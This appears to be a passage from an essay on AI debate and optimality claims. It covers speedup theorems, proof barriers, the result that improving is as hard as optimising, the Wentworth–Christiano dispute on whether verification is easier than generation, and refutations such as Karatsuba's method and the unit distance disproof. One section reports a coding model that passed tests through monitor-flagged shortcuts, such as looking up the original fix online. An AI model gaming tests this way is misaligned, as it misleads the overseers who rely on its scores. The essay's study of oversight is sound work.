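With R(t) = 2ᵗ, if the old program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on one of these inputs, the new one takes at most 1,000. The theorem also applies to the new program, and so on without end. Any claim that a program for f is the fastest is therefore false, and a challenger can prove this by citing the theorem, without producing a faster program.

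However, Blum later proved that when R is large enough, no procedure can take any program for such a function and always return one that is faster by that margin. van Emde Boas traces the difficulty to the standard construction, in which the faster program skips some expensive calculations and relies instead on stored information about the first few inputs. How much it needs to store is unpredictable, and with the wrong amount it gives some wrong answers. The challenger can produce a finite list of candidates that are all about equally fast, at least one of which is correct, but has no general way to tell which.

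This matters less in practice because such functions do not seem to turn up in ordinary work. Several papers, including *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, point out that Blum's function is artificial, and *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports a widespread belief that no natural problem behaves this way. The faster program may also be faster only on inputs too large for anyone to use.

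A claimant can also avoid Blum's theorem by narrowing the option set. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) considers only provably correct programs with a provable limit on their running time that is quick to calculate. Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times the limit of any such program, plus some overhead. It searches through proofs for faster programs while running the fastest one found so far. If the shortest proof for the best program is 1,000 bits long, the guarantee allows the overhead to exceed 10³⁰⁰ steps. The algorithm is therefore close to the best possible if the measure of value ignores fixed overhead, but it is useless in practice.

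### "No better proof strategy exists"

A mathematician or an AI system that does mathematics might defend an approach to a hard problem by saying that no better one exists. The strongest support for such a claim usually comes from barrier results, theorems showing that a whole class of methods can't solve a certain problem. The best-known ones concern P versus NP.

The first is relativisation. An argument about what programs can do relativises if it remains valid when every program can consult a black box that answers questions of one fixed kind in a single step, whatever the box answers. Many standard arguments relativise. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one box that would make P equal to NP and another that would make them different. A relativising argument would have to give the same answer for both boxes, so it cannot settle whether P equals NP.

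In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier, natural proofs. To show that small circuits can't compute some function, researchers had often looked for a property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit has, and that a computer can test fairly quickly. Such a property would also distinguish truly random functions from pseudorandom functions, which small circuits can compute but which are designed to look random. If strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers assume, then no such property can show that a function is too hard for small circuits in general.

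These theorems save researchers from wasted effort, but each rules out only one class of arguments. Around 1990, researchers proved that a fast judge with access to random numbers can settle any question in PSPACE by questioning one powerful, untrusted prover. The same statement is false when the computations can consult certain black boxes, so no relativising argument could have proved it. The proof turned logical formulas into polynomials, a method that does not relativise.

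A claimant who cites a barrier has therefore ruled out only one family of strategies, but the claim was about all of them. The challenger can ask for a proof that every remaining strategy fails too, which no barrier result provides. Even when a statement provably doesn't follow from one set of axioms, it may still follow from a stronger set. A barrier also doesn't compare the strategies outside the family it rules out, so it gives no reason to prefer the claimant's.

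### Attacking the bound

Once the claimant has offered a bound, the challenger no longer needs a better option. It is enough to find a wrong step in the proof. Suppose a claimant says that the workshop's best plan is x = 2 and y = 2, which earns 10, and multiplies the first constraint by 2.5 to get:

2.5x + 2.5y ≤ 10

The claimant concludes that no plan earns more than 10. But each unit of the first product earns 3, and this inequality counts only 2.5, so it does not prove the bound. The challenger can point this out without knowing that another plan earns 11.

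It is less obvious where to look for errors in the tour certificate. If one of the 18,312 rules excluded a real tour, the bound could be too high and the proof could miss a shorter tour. The same could happen if the search tree left out a group of tours. Rounding errors are another risk, because linear programming software often returns slightly invalid solutions. Applegate and colleagues guard against this by storing the weights in a number format that allows exact addition and subtraction, and by adjusting the solution so it always gives a valid bound. The challenger can also look for a mistake in the checking program.

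A debate could greatly reduce the judge's share of this work. Nearly all of the 568.9 hours of checking went into 826 unusual rules, and the slowest of these took 39.6 hours to check. If the challenger says that a particular rule is false, the judge only has to check that rule.

The search tree also repeatedly splits the option set, but each group of tours at the end of the tree comes with a proven bound that a computer can check, rather than a bare denial. For the 85,900 cities, checking the bounds for every group took 69.9 seconds after the computer had checked the rules.

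A proof with a wrong step fails, but the option may still be the best. If a claimant had proposed the plan that earns 11 and made an arithmetic mistake in the proof, the plan would still be optimal. The debaters should therefore agree in advance whether the claimant has to prove that nothing better exists or only has to be right about it. If a proof is required, the challenger wins by finding a mistake that the claimant can't repair. Otherwise, finding the mistake removes the claimant's evidence, but the challenger still has to show that something better exists.

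## Searching for a better alternative

If the claimant offers no proof, or the challenger has found a flaw in it, the challenger still has to look for something better. For a large class of problems, this is not much easier than finding the best option, even though the challenger needs only one improvement, however small, and can start from the claimant's option. Schulz, Weismantel and Ziegler (1995) proved in *0/1–Integer Programming* that, for these problems, anyone who can always find an improvement when there is one can also find the best option with only moderately more work.

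### Improving is as hard as optimising

The theorem covers problems in which each option is a selection from the same n items. The option set can be any fixed collection of such selections. Each item has a whole-number weight, and an option's value is the sum of its items' weights. Many planning problems fit this description, including the travelling salesman problem, where each item is a link between two cities and longer links have lower weights.

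Schulz and colleagues compare two tasks:

- **Optimisation:** given the weights, find an option with the highest value.
- **Augmentation:** given the weights and an option x, find any option with a higher value than x, or correctly report that there is none.

Augmentation is the challenger's task of finding an option better than x. Someone who can optimise can do this by finding the best option and comparing it with x. More surprisingly, someone who can augment can also optimise.

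The simplest way to turn a challenger into an optimiser is to start with any option and keep asking for an improvement on the latest one until the challenger reports that there is none. This always ends at a best option, but it can take an extremely long time. *Restarting Algorithms* (Pokutta, 2020) gives an example in which the weights are powers of 2 and every combination of items is available. With 20 items, the weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288. The best option includes every item and is worth 1,048,575. If the search starts with no items and the challenger always returns an option worth exactly 1 more, reaching the best option takes 1,048,575 steps, even though each answer is a valid refutation.

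### The proof, one binary digit at a time

Schulz and colleagues avoid this by having the challenger work with rough weights first. They write each weight in binary, with zeros in front so that all the weights have the same number of digits, and proceed as follows:

1. Keep only the first digit of each weight, so that every item is worth 0 or 1. Start with any available option and ask for improvements until there are none.
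2. Bring back the next digit of each weight. Start with the best option from the previous phase and again ask for improvements until there are none.
3. Repeat until all the digits are back. The weights are now the real ones, so the last phase ends with a best option for the original problem.

The method is fast because each phase starts close to its own best option. Bringing back a digit doubles every weight and then adds 0 or 1. If w stands for the old weights and b for the added digits, the new weights are 2w + b. Suppose x was the best option under w, and y is any other available option. Then:

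new value(y) − new value(x) = 2 × [w(y) − w(x)] + [b(y) − b(x)] ≤ 0 + n

The first bracket can't be positive, because x was the best option under the old weights. The second can't exceed n, because b adds at most 1 for each of the n items. So no option is more than n better than x. Because all values are whole numbers, each improvement gains at least 1, so a phase has at most n improvements. The same limit applies to the first phase, where every item is worth at most 1.

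With 20 items and weights up to 524,288, which has 20 binary digits, there are 20 phases. Each phase needs at most 20 improvements and one final call to confirm that no more exist, so the total is at most 20 × 21 = 420 calls. Pokutta's weights need at most 40 calls, because each phase adds 1 to the weight of only one item and so allows at most one improvement.

The argument assumes that no weight is negative. If an item has a negative weight, the method still works after swapping the meanings of "include" and "leave out" for that item. Very large weights would require many phases, but Schulz and colleagues use an earlier method by András Frank and Éva Tardos to replace them with smaller ones that rank every pair of options the same way. The limit on the number of calls then depends only on n.

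A town has a budget of 4 million and is considering a bridge, a clinic and a library. The bridge costs 4 million and is worth 5 points to the town. The clinic and the library each cost 2 million and are worth 3 points. The town can afford the bridge alone, or either or both of the others. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011.

| Digits kept | Bridge | Clinic | Library | Best option found | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
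| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Bridge, worth 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Bridge, worth 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | Clinic and library, worth 6 | 2 |

The search starts with no projects. In the first phase, the challenger finds the bridge and then reports that nothing is better. In the second, the clinic and library together only tie with the bridge, so the challenger finds no improvement. In the third, the clinic and library beat the bridge 6 to 5, and one more call confirms that nothing beats them.

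### Saying only yes or no

Schulz later extended the equivalence to 15 problems about option sets of this kind. One is deciding whether a given option is the best, without having to name a better one. Someone who gets reliable yes-or-no answers to such questions can use them to construct a better option, which is the challenger's task.

Suppose the town proposes the bridge and can consult a tester who answers only yes or no. The weights are in the order bridge, clinic, library:

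1. Is the bridge the best option when the weights are 5, 3 and 3? The answer is no, so something beats it.
2. Is it the best when the weights are 105, 3 and 3? The extra 100 rules out any option without the bridge. The answer is yes, so every option that beats the bridge under the real weights must leave the bridge out.
3. Is it the best when the weights are 5, −97 and 3? The penalty rules out any option with the clinic. The answer is yes, so every better option must include the clinic.
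4. Is it the best when the weights are 5, 3 and −97? The answer is yes, so every better option must include the library.

So the better option is the clinic and the library. If the tester had answered no to one of the last three questions, some better option would have matched the proposal on that item, and the town would have left the altered weight in place and moved on to the next item. With n items, this method takes n + 1 questions.

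### What this means for a challenger

A challenger who reliably refutes false optimality claims can be turned into an optimiser, and so can a judge who reliably recognises such claims as false. For problems of this kind, a fast checker that catches every false claim would therefore also provide a fast way to find the best option. Schulz and colleagues point out that if optimisation is NP-hard, no fast method can solve augmentation either, unless P = NP.

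This is a problem for debate. If developers could train a challenger that never missed a better option, they wouldn't need a claimant, because they could have the challenger keep improving any available option until it found nothing better. Without such a challenger, some false claims will go unrefuted.

"Moderately more work" can be a lot in practice. With 1,000 items and 20-digit weights, the method may need 20 × 1,001 = 20,020 calls. If finding the best option takes a year, the theorem doesn't rule out a challenger who answers each call in 26 minutes, which most people would consider much easier. The advantage matters less as problems grow. If the time to find the best option doubles with each extra item, being 20,020 times faster lets the challenger handle only about 14 more items.

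The theorem is also about the worst case. It applies to a challenger that never fails, but a challenger can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Suppose a challenger finds improvements easily until an option is close to the best, and then starts to miss them. Using it as an optimiser would produce a good option, but often not the best one. The theorem doesn't show that such a challenger is hard to build.

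The proof also needs a challenger who can find improvements under any set of weights. In the town example, the second phase uses a weight of 2 for the bridge and 1 for each of the other projects, although nobody values the projects that way. Similarly, there is no reason to expect a challenger trained to find language models with a lower loss to be good at finding improvements under a rounded version of the loss. A developer who can only ask the challenger about the real measure has to use the simple method, which can take over a million steps with just 20 items.

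Debaters can avoid this problem by agreeing on a margin of victory. If all values lie between 0 and 100 and a rival must be at least 1 better to count, a chain of improvements can have at most 100 steps. So if a challenger can find a rival that meets the margin whenever one exists, even for only that one measure, then calling the challenger at most 101 times is enough to get from any option to one that nothing beats by the margin. This argument doesn't need yes-or-no items or values that are sums of weights, so it applies to neural network architectures, which the theorem does not cover. A challenger who could refute every false claim that "no better architecture exists" could design a nearly optimal one.

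Having the proposed option to start from doesn't help a challenger in the worst case, because the challenger in the theorem has it too. But knowing how the claimant arrived at the option can help a great deal. If a plan involves 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and the challenger knows which ten the claimant guessed and that the rest are right, there are only 1,024 combinations to try. A challenger that is a copy of the claimant may well know where the claimant tends to guess. This kind of knowledge, which the theorem does not cover, is probably the best reason to expect challengers to do better than the worst case.

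### Is checking easier than doing?

People in AI safety have long disagreed about whether checking work is easier than doing it. This matters because some plans for making advanced AI safe would have AI systems do the safety research while people check the results. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* lists "Evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism and calls it a very general principle.

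John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the intuition that verification is easier comes from problems in NP, where checking a solution is easy by definition. Writing a program that eventually halts is easy, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, one of the originators of debate, replied that people's intuitions come from everyday experience, where it's easier to review a paper than to write one, and easier to tell that software is useful than to write it. He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be hard to judge, but the person who asked for it can say "could you make it taller?" Similarly, someone who receives a baffling program can send it back and ask for one that obviously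 halts.

Wentworth answered that this works badly against an adversary, who will look for flawed cases that seem fine to the checker. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He also thinks writing a secure program is easier than confirming that a given program has no security holes.

Christiano granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem. But he said that once someone has correctly pointed one out, it is "quite easy to verify" the claim, and that AI systems can point out such problems.

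Wentworth and Christiano are largely talking about different people's effort. Wentworth's halting and security examples are about the effort a challenger needs to find a flaw that nobody has pointed out. Christiano's reply about security is about the effort a judge needs to check a flaw after someone has found it. When Christiano compares reviewing a paper with writing one, he is comparing the combined effort of the challenger and the judge with the claimant's effort.

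Christiano's reply also works better for security than for optimality. Refuting "this code is secure" requires finding a fault in code that already exists, while refuting "this is the best design" requires producing a better one, and the equivalence theorem shows how hard that can be. Sending the work back doesn't help much either, because a claimant may have no way to make it obvious that a design is the best, whereas a programmer can always write a program that obviously halts.

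They also disagreed about whether some flaws are hard to recognise even when someone points them out. Wentworth argued that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise. He had looked at entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once told about it. He added that someone who claims to have found a software vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system. Similarly, a judge can test the claim that a program is the fastest available by running both it and the proposed alternative.

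### Choosing a refrigerator

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024). He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects the same problem when people delegate safety research to AI.

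In the comments, Wentworth considers choosing the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. He can't write down a test for this. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was the best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. Here Wentworth has moved to the difficulty of judging an alternative, since he might not know which refrigerator to buy even if someone put a better one next to the proposed one.

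Another commenter objected that complexity theory hardly applies here, because Wentworth hasn't stated a computational problem. If he could write down a formula that scored each refrigerator, choosing the best would be easy. This seems right, since scoring all 200 refrigerators in a shop would take only 200 evaluations. The difficulty is in measuring value, so a faster challenger wouldn't help Wentworth, but it might help him to spend a few hours deciding how much he cares about noise, running costs and shelf space.

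The example shows that checking can be too hard to rely on, but not that it is harder than doing the work. Wentworth may be bad at spotting a refrigerator's faults, but he would presumably be worse at building a refrigerator without them. Even so, a judge deciding whether to accept an optimality claim needs to know that checking can be unreliable.

In 2022, Wentworth and Christiano disagreed about how much better a portable air conditioner works with two hoses than with one, and they tested it. In *Preregistration*, Wentworth thought it much more likely that the official energy ratings were worthless and a consumer guide had botched its test than that a second hose made only a small difference. He reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that, by the measure he had committed to in advance, the second hose helped much less than either man had predicted. He also concluded that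 this measure mostly hadn't captured what he intended. He thought a different analysis of his data was more accurate, but warned readers to be suspicious of it because he hadn't planned it beforehand. The comparison went wrong even though both options were known from the start and nobody had to search for an alternative.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* takes a position between the two. It argues that some kinds of safety research are much easier to evaluate than others, and that the prospects are best for work that people can check with experiments or formal methods.

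### When writing code became the easy part

By 2026, several papers on coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with little supervision, were describing software as harder to check than to write, though it had once been a good example of the reverse. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, argues that agents can now produce complex solutions fairly easily and that reliably checking them has become the harder problem. Tests capture only part of what users want, and users often can't say what they want until they see a program that gets it wrong.

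The team's own results show how this can affect a comparison. The team trained a model to fix software bugs, rewarding it for passing tests, and evaluated it on three benchmarks. On average, the model passed the tests in 68.8% of attempts, but in 28.6% of all attempts it passed after doing something that a monitoring system flagged as a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. A second version, penalised for such shortcuts during training, passed in only 61.1% of attempts. A judge who compared test scores would choose the first model, even though the second passed more often without a flagged shortcut (60.5% of attempts, against 40.2%). These last figures depend on the monitoring system, and the second model may have learned some shortcuts that the system doesn't detect.

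Others have reached similar conclusions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that checking what agents did is often a bigger obstacle to training them than their raw ability. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human reviewers can't keep up with the code agents produce, and that agents should review it instead. The evidence on cost is thinner than these statements suggest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that it is only a hypothesis that checking is the dominant cost of agent-written software, and that its proponents supported it with anecdotes and did not quantify it. The paper accepts that when a large change comes with weak tests, verifying it can cost much more than simply accepting it.

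Checking more steps can raise the cost without solving more tasks. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that an agent solved 76.0% of tasks at 2.32 times the usual cost with a check on its proposed action at every step. It solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the usual cost with checks on only the 4% of steps where it was finishing up.

With formal proof, part of the checking can take people almost no effort. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes agents that write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification that might be only 25 lines long. A small trusted program checks the proof, so people can concentrate on whether the specification describes what they want. But Wentworth had already written in his refrigerator comment that stating his wishes in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code.

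All of these papers are about whether a program does its job, which is an easier question than whether a better program exists. For optimality claims, fast code generation mainly helps the challenger, who can now produce 50 rival programs in the time it used to take to write one. The judge then has to find out whether any of the 50 is better. A sensible rule would make the challenger commit to one rival, so that the challenger does most of the checking.

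### Changing the proposal

For challengers with limited time, the easiest search is to change one or two things in the proposed option. A plan with 1,000 yes-or-no choices has 1,000 single changes and 499,500 pairs of changes, which a computer can try quickly if each evaluation is fast. If one of these changes gives a better plan, the judge can easily compare it with the original because the two are almost identical.

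This search misses improvements that require several changes at once. Suppose the town has proposed the bridge. Dropping it leaves no projects, and adding another project exceeds the budget. Swapping the bridge for the clinic or the library reduces the value from 5 to 3. The only improvement is to drop the bridge and add both the clinic and the library, which takes three changes. With 1,000 choices, there are about 166 million ways to make three changes, and each further change multiplies the number by hundreds.

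Schulz and colleagues call a change irreducible if nobody can split it into two smaller changes that would each lead to an available option on their own. The town's three-part change is irreducible. They proved that finding irreducible improvements is as hard as finding the best option, so the theorem still applies to a challenger who looks only for changes with no unnecessary parts.

Pokutta describes a way to choose which changes to look for first. The challenger sets a threshold and accepts only changes that gain more than that amount per item altered. When none are left, the challenger halves the threshold and continues, until a gain of 1 would count even if it required altering every item. With n items, each improvement after the first halving closes at least 1/(2n) of the gap to the best plan that remained when the threshold last dropped. For 20 items, that is 1/40. A challenger who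 runs out of time will therefore have looked first for the changes with the largest gains for their size. In the town, the search would find the clinic and library late, because that change gains only 1 point for three alterations.

### Starting again without seeing the proposal

A challenger who has studied the proposal may adopt its assumptions without noticing. One remedy is to give the original problem to someone who hasn't seen the proposal, then compare their solution with it. Pokutta notes that people often restart searches from random points when a problem has many local optima, which are options that no small change improves. They hope that one of these points leads to the best option, but there is usually no guarantee.

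Each fresh start takes about as much effort as one of the claimant's attempts. If the claimant kept the best of m attempts, and the challenger makes k independent attempts by the same method, the chance that one of the challenger's is the best of all is k/(k + m), ignoring ties. If the claimant made nine attempts, a single fresh start has a one in ten chance of beating them all, and the challenger needs nine attempts to have an even chance. It therefore helps to ask how many attempts the claimant made.

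The formula is too optimistic if the challenger and the claimant share blind spots, as two copies of the same AI model are likely to. If neither copy would ever think of a certain design, they won't find it in a hundred fresh starts. A different model, or a person from another field, might find it on the first attempt despite being less skilled overall.

Designing from scratch can also miss small improvements to the proposal. The challenger may spend weeks on a new design that turns out slightly worse than the proposal, when removing one unnecessary part from the proposal would have refuted the claim.

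### Relaxing one constraint

The challenger can also ignore one of the rules, look for a better option, and then try to bring it back within the rules. With a budget of 6 million, the town could build the bridge and the clinic, for a value of 8. To get back to 4 million, it has to drop something. If it drops the bridge, it can afford the clinic and the library, which is the option that one or two changes to the proposal couldn't reach.

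If the challenger can't change the new option to fit the rules, it doesn't refute the claim, because it isn't in the option set. It may still be worth showing to whoever set the rules, who may not have known that they exclude a better option. If the challenger can prove that nothing is better even with the constraint relaxed, then nothing is better with it in place, so the claim is true and the search can stop.

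When the claimant has proved optimality with a linear programme, the weights in the proof suggest which constraint to relax. In the workshop example, the weights were 2 for labour and 1 for material. One more hour of labour would therefore add 2 to earnings, while material for one more unit of the first product would add 1, so the challenger should ask about the working hours first.

Relaxing one constraint at a time misses cases where two constraints block the same improvement. If a factory needs both a second machine and a second operator to increase its output, adding only one of them won't help, so a challenger who tries them separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

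## Optimality claims that were refuted, and what it took

Challengers sometimes find a better option even when the leading people in a field have long believed that none exists. In the four cases below, finding the better option took from a week to decades, while checking it took from a minute to some days of specialists' time.

### Multiplying whole numbers

The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes n² single-digit products. People have used it for about 4,000 years, possibly longer. In autumn 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar at Moscow State University that he thought any method would need on the order of n² steps. The University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think* says he reasoned that if a better method existed, someone would already have discovered it.

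Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, came back within a week with a better method, according to Scientific American. He split each number into two halves. With two-digit numbers, the halves are single digits:

(10a + b)(10c + d) = 100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd

This seems to need four products: ac, ad, bc and bd. But the answer uses ad and bc only through their sum, and a single extra product gives that sum:

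ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd

For 47 × 82, ac is 32 and bd is 14. The extra product is (4 + 7)(8 + 2) = 110, so the middle term is 110 − 32 − 14 = 64. The answer is 3,200 + 640 + 14 = 3,854, from three products instead of four.

The trick refutes Kolmogorov's conjecture only when it is used again on each of the three smaller products, and so on down to single digits. Used once, it saves one product in four, and three quarters of n² still grows in proportion to n². Numbers with 1,024 digits can be halved ten times before only single digits are left. Four products at each stage would make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 single-digit products, while three make 3¹⁰ = 59,049, plus a few more because a sum like a + b can have an extra digit. In general, the work grows as n to the power 1.585.

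People had suspected since antiquity that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires on the order of n² steps, but the formal conjecture was refuted within a week. *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (Karatsuba and Ofman, 1962) describes the faster method in two pages, and Kolmogorov presented the paper to the journal. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the key identity in a minute.

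Kolmogorov reasoned as if people had spent the 4,000 years they used the usual multiplication method searching for a faster one. Most of them presumably just wanted an answer and had no interest in a method that is faster only for very long numbers.

### Multiplying matrices

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices (grids of numbers with two rows and two columns) takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the answer is the sum of two products. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven. By a common account, he had been trying to prove that eight were necessary.

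Take the top-right entry of the answer, which is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen gets it by adding two different products:

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

The terms in a₁₁b₂₂ cancel. The entry still takes two products, but each is also used to compute another entry. Sharing products this way reduces the total for all four entries to seven.

Two years later, Shmuel Winograd proved that six products are never enough to multiply two 2×2 matrices. Seven are known to suffice, so the claim that seven is the best possible cannot be refuted.

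A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 products. Seven is the minimum at each level, but that doesn't make 49 the minimum overall, because a method for 4×4 matrices doesn't have to work in blocks. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 products for matrices of complex numbers, improving on a figure that had stood for 56 years. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and an automatic scorer decides which to develop further.

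The claim had held only for a carefully defined set of methods. When the entries are ordinary numbers, a method that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 multiplies two 4×4 matrices with only 46 products. It relies on ab being equal to ba, which fails for matrices, so it can't be used to multiply larger matrices block by block. In 2022 an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, found a method with 47 products, but for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

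AlphaEvolve's method needed complex numbers, which left room to defend the old figure. About a month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) transformed the method into one that uses only rational numbers. In March 2026, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gave a version with smaller rounding errors. By September, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) had a version that needs only 204 other operations, such as additions, and works in any number system that allows division by 2. All three versions still use 48 multiplications.

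The gain is small in one round and grows with each additional round. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds with 49 products require about 282 million multiplications, while five rounds with 48 require about 255 million, or 10% fewer. A computer can check the method in well under a second by expanding the 48 products and confirming that 4,096 coefficients are correct.

### How often does such a search succeed?

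In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The system rediscovered the best known result in most of them and found a better one in several. In others it fell short of known results. The paper's summary gives no counts for "most" and "several".

AlphaEvolve usually looks for programs that search for a good construction, rather than for the construction itself. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and the system keeps and varies the programs that do well. Programs that search broadly tend to do best early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do best near a good solution.

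Some refutations took little time or money. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. On one fairly simple problem, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small language model many times, for a few dollars in total. Few people had probably tried hard to beat that bound before. On a harder problem, the small model never produced the most elaborate constructions.

Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a weaker one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model adds variety, though its ideas are worse on average. They also think that human experts using conventional methods could have matched some of the improvements. The system is weak on problems where a slightly better attempt doesn't earn a slightly better score.

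### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

A grid with a different spacing does better. Among points with whole-number coordinates, two points are √65 apart if the horizontal and vertical gaps are 1 and 8, or 4 and 7, because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. Counting every direction, a point far from the edge has 16 partners at that distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by the next such prime, 17, gives 1,105 and 32 partners, but the longer distance needs a larger grid.

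The best grids of n points have about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit-distance pairs, where c is a constant. The extra exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the extra exponent shrinks towards zero for every arrangement, which would make grids essentially the best.

Most specialists believed Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture for 80 years. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982, and later $500. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Noga Alon writes that it would be fair to say every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an internal model had disproved the conjecture.

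The counterexample generalises the grid. Erdős's grid points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new construction replaces them with larger number systems and proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Each number in such a system has many coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in the plane. Together, the numbers form a lattice (a regular array of points) in a space of many dimensions.
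2. In these systems an ordinary prime can split into many factors. Recombining the factors in different ways gives a huge collection of "unit" numbers, whose length is 1 in every coordinate.
3. Take all the lattice points within a bounded region. Adding a unit number to one of them often leads to another point in the region.
4. Keep only the first coordinate of every point, which puts all the points in the plane. Since a unit number has length 1 in that coordinate, each such pair is exactly one unit apart.

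As the number of coordinates increases, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of points. A theorem from the 1960s provides an infinite sequence of number systems in which the lattice stays dense enough for this to work. For infinitely many values of n, this gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. This contradicts the conjecture, which required the extra exponent to tend to zero as n grows.

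The value of δ in the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, raised it to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Even this beats the best grids only when n has more than around 10²¹ digits, because the grids' extra exponent, roughly 0.69/ln(ln n), stays above 0.014 until then. The conjecture was about growth, so the refutation is complete, but it does not give a better arrangement of a million points.

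### Why nobody had found it

Mathematicians spent surprisingly little of the 80 years looking for a counterexample. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks most of the human effort went into trying to prove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

Jacob Tsimerman tried using number systems with a bounded number of coordinates, but made no progress. He had also thought of letting the number of coordinates grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. The obvious first step is to pick one larger number system and let the region grow, as Erdős did with the grid. Sawin explains that this is discouraging because it gives Erdős's bound again with any such system. The improvement appears only if the region stays fixed while the systems change.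 A challenger who changes one thing at a time sees no gain, as with the town that has to drop its bridge and build two other projects.

OpenAI found this counterexample while testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced the proof in one go. Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, observes that the model spent most of its reasoning on constructing a counterexample.

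A second AI system soon reached the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of AI agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the agents had a 22-page draft with the same central design.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that human experts would have found the counterexample if the right group had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. But nothing would have prompted anyone to assemble that group. Gowers makes a similar point by asking which hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. His first hint is to look for a counterexample. A debate gives the challenger this hint, since the challenger wins by finding one, and in this case the hint was probably very useful.

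Checking the proof took only a few specialists. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified it inside OpenAI, then asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the algebraic number theory involved. Litt writes that he was soon convinced. The nine outside mathematicians then worked out a simpler version. Sawin, for example, saw that a single prime could replace the many primes in the original. A reader with graduate-level number theory can now follow the full argument in a few pages.

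Not all nine necessarily went through every line. Gowers says he lacks the background to assess the proof in detail. Victor Wang thinks verification went relatively smoothly because the argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. A lay judge could check Karatsuba's identity alone but would need help with every step of this proof.

### Training a small language model

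In the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model, each new record refutes the claim that the previous recipe was the fastest possible. The first recorded time, in May 2024, was 45 minutes. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut it to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster. Nearly 100 records were set in those 29 months, so each lasted nine or ten days on average.

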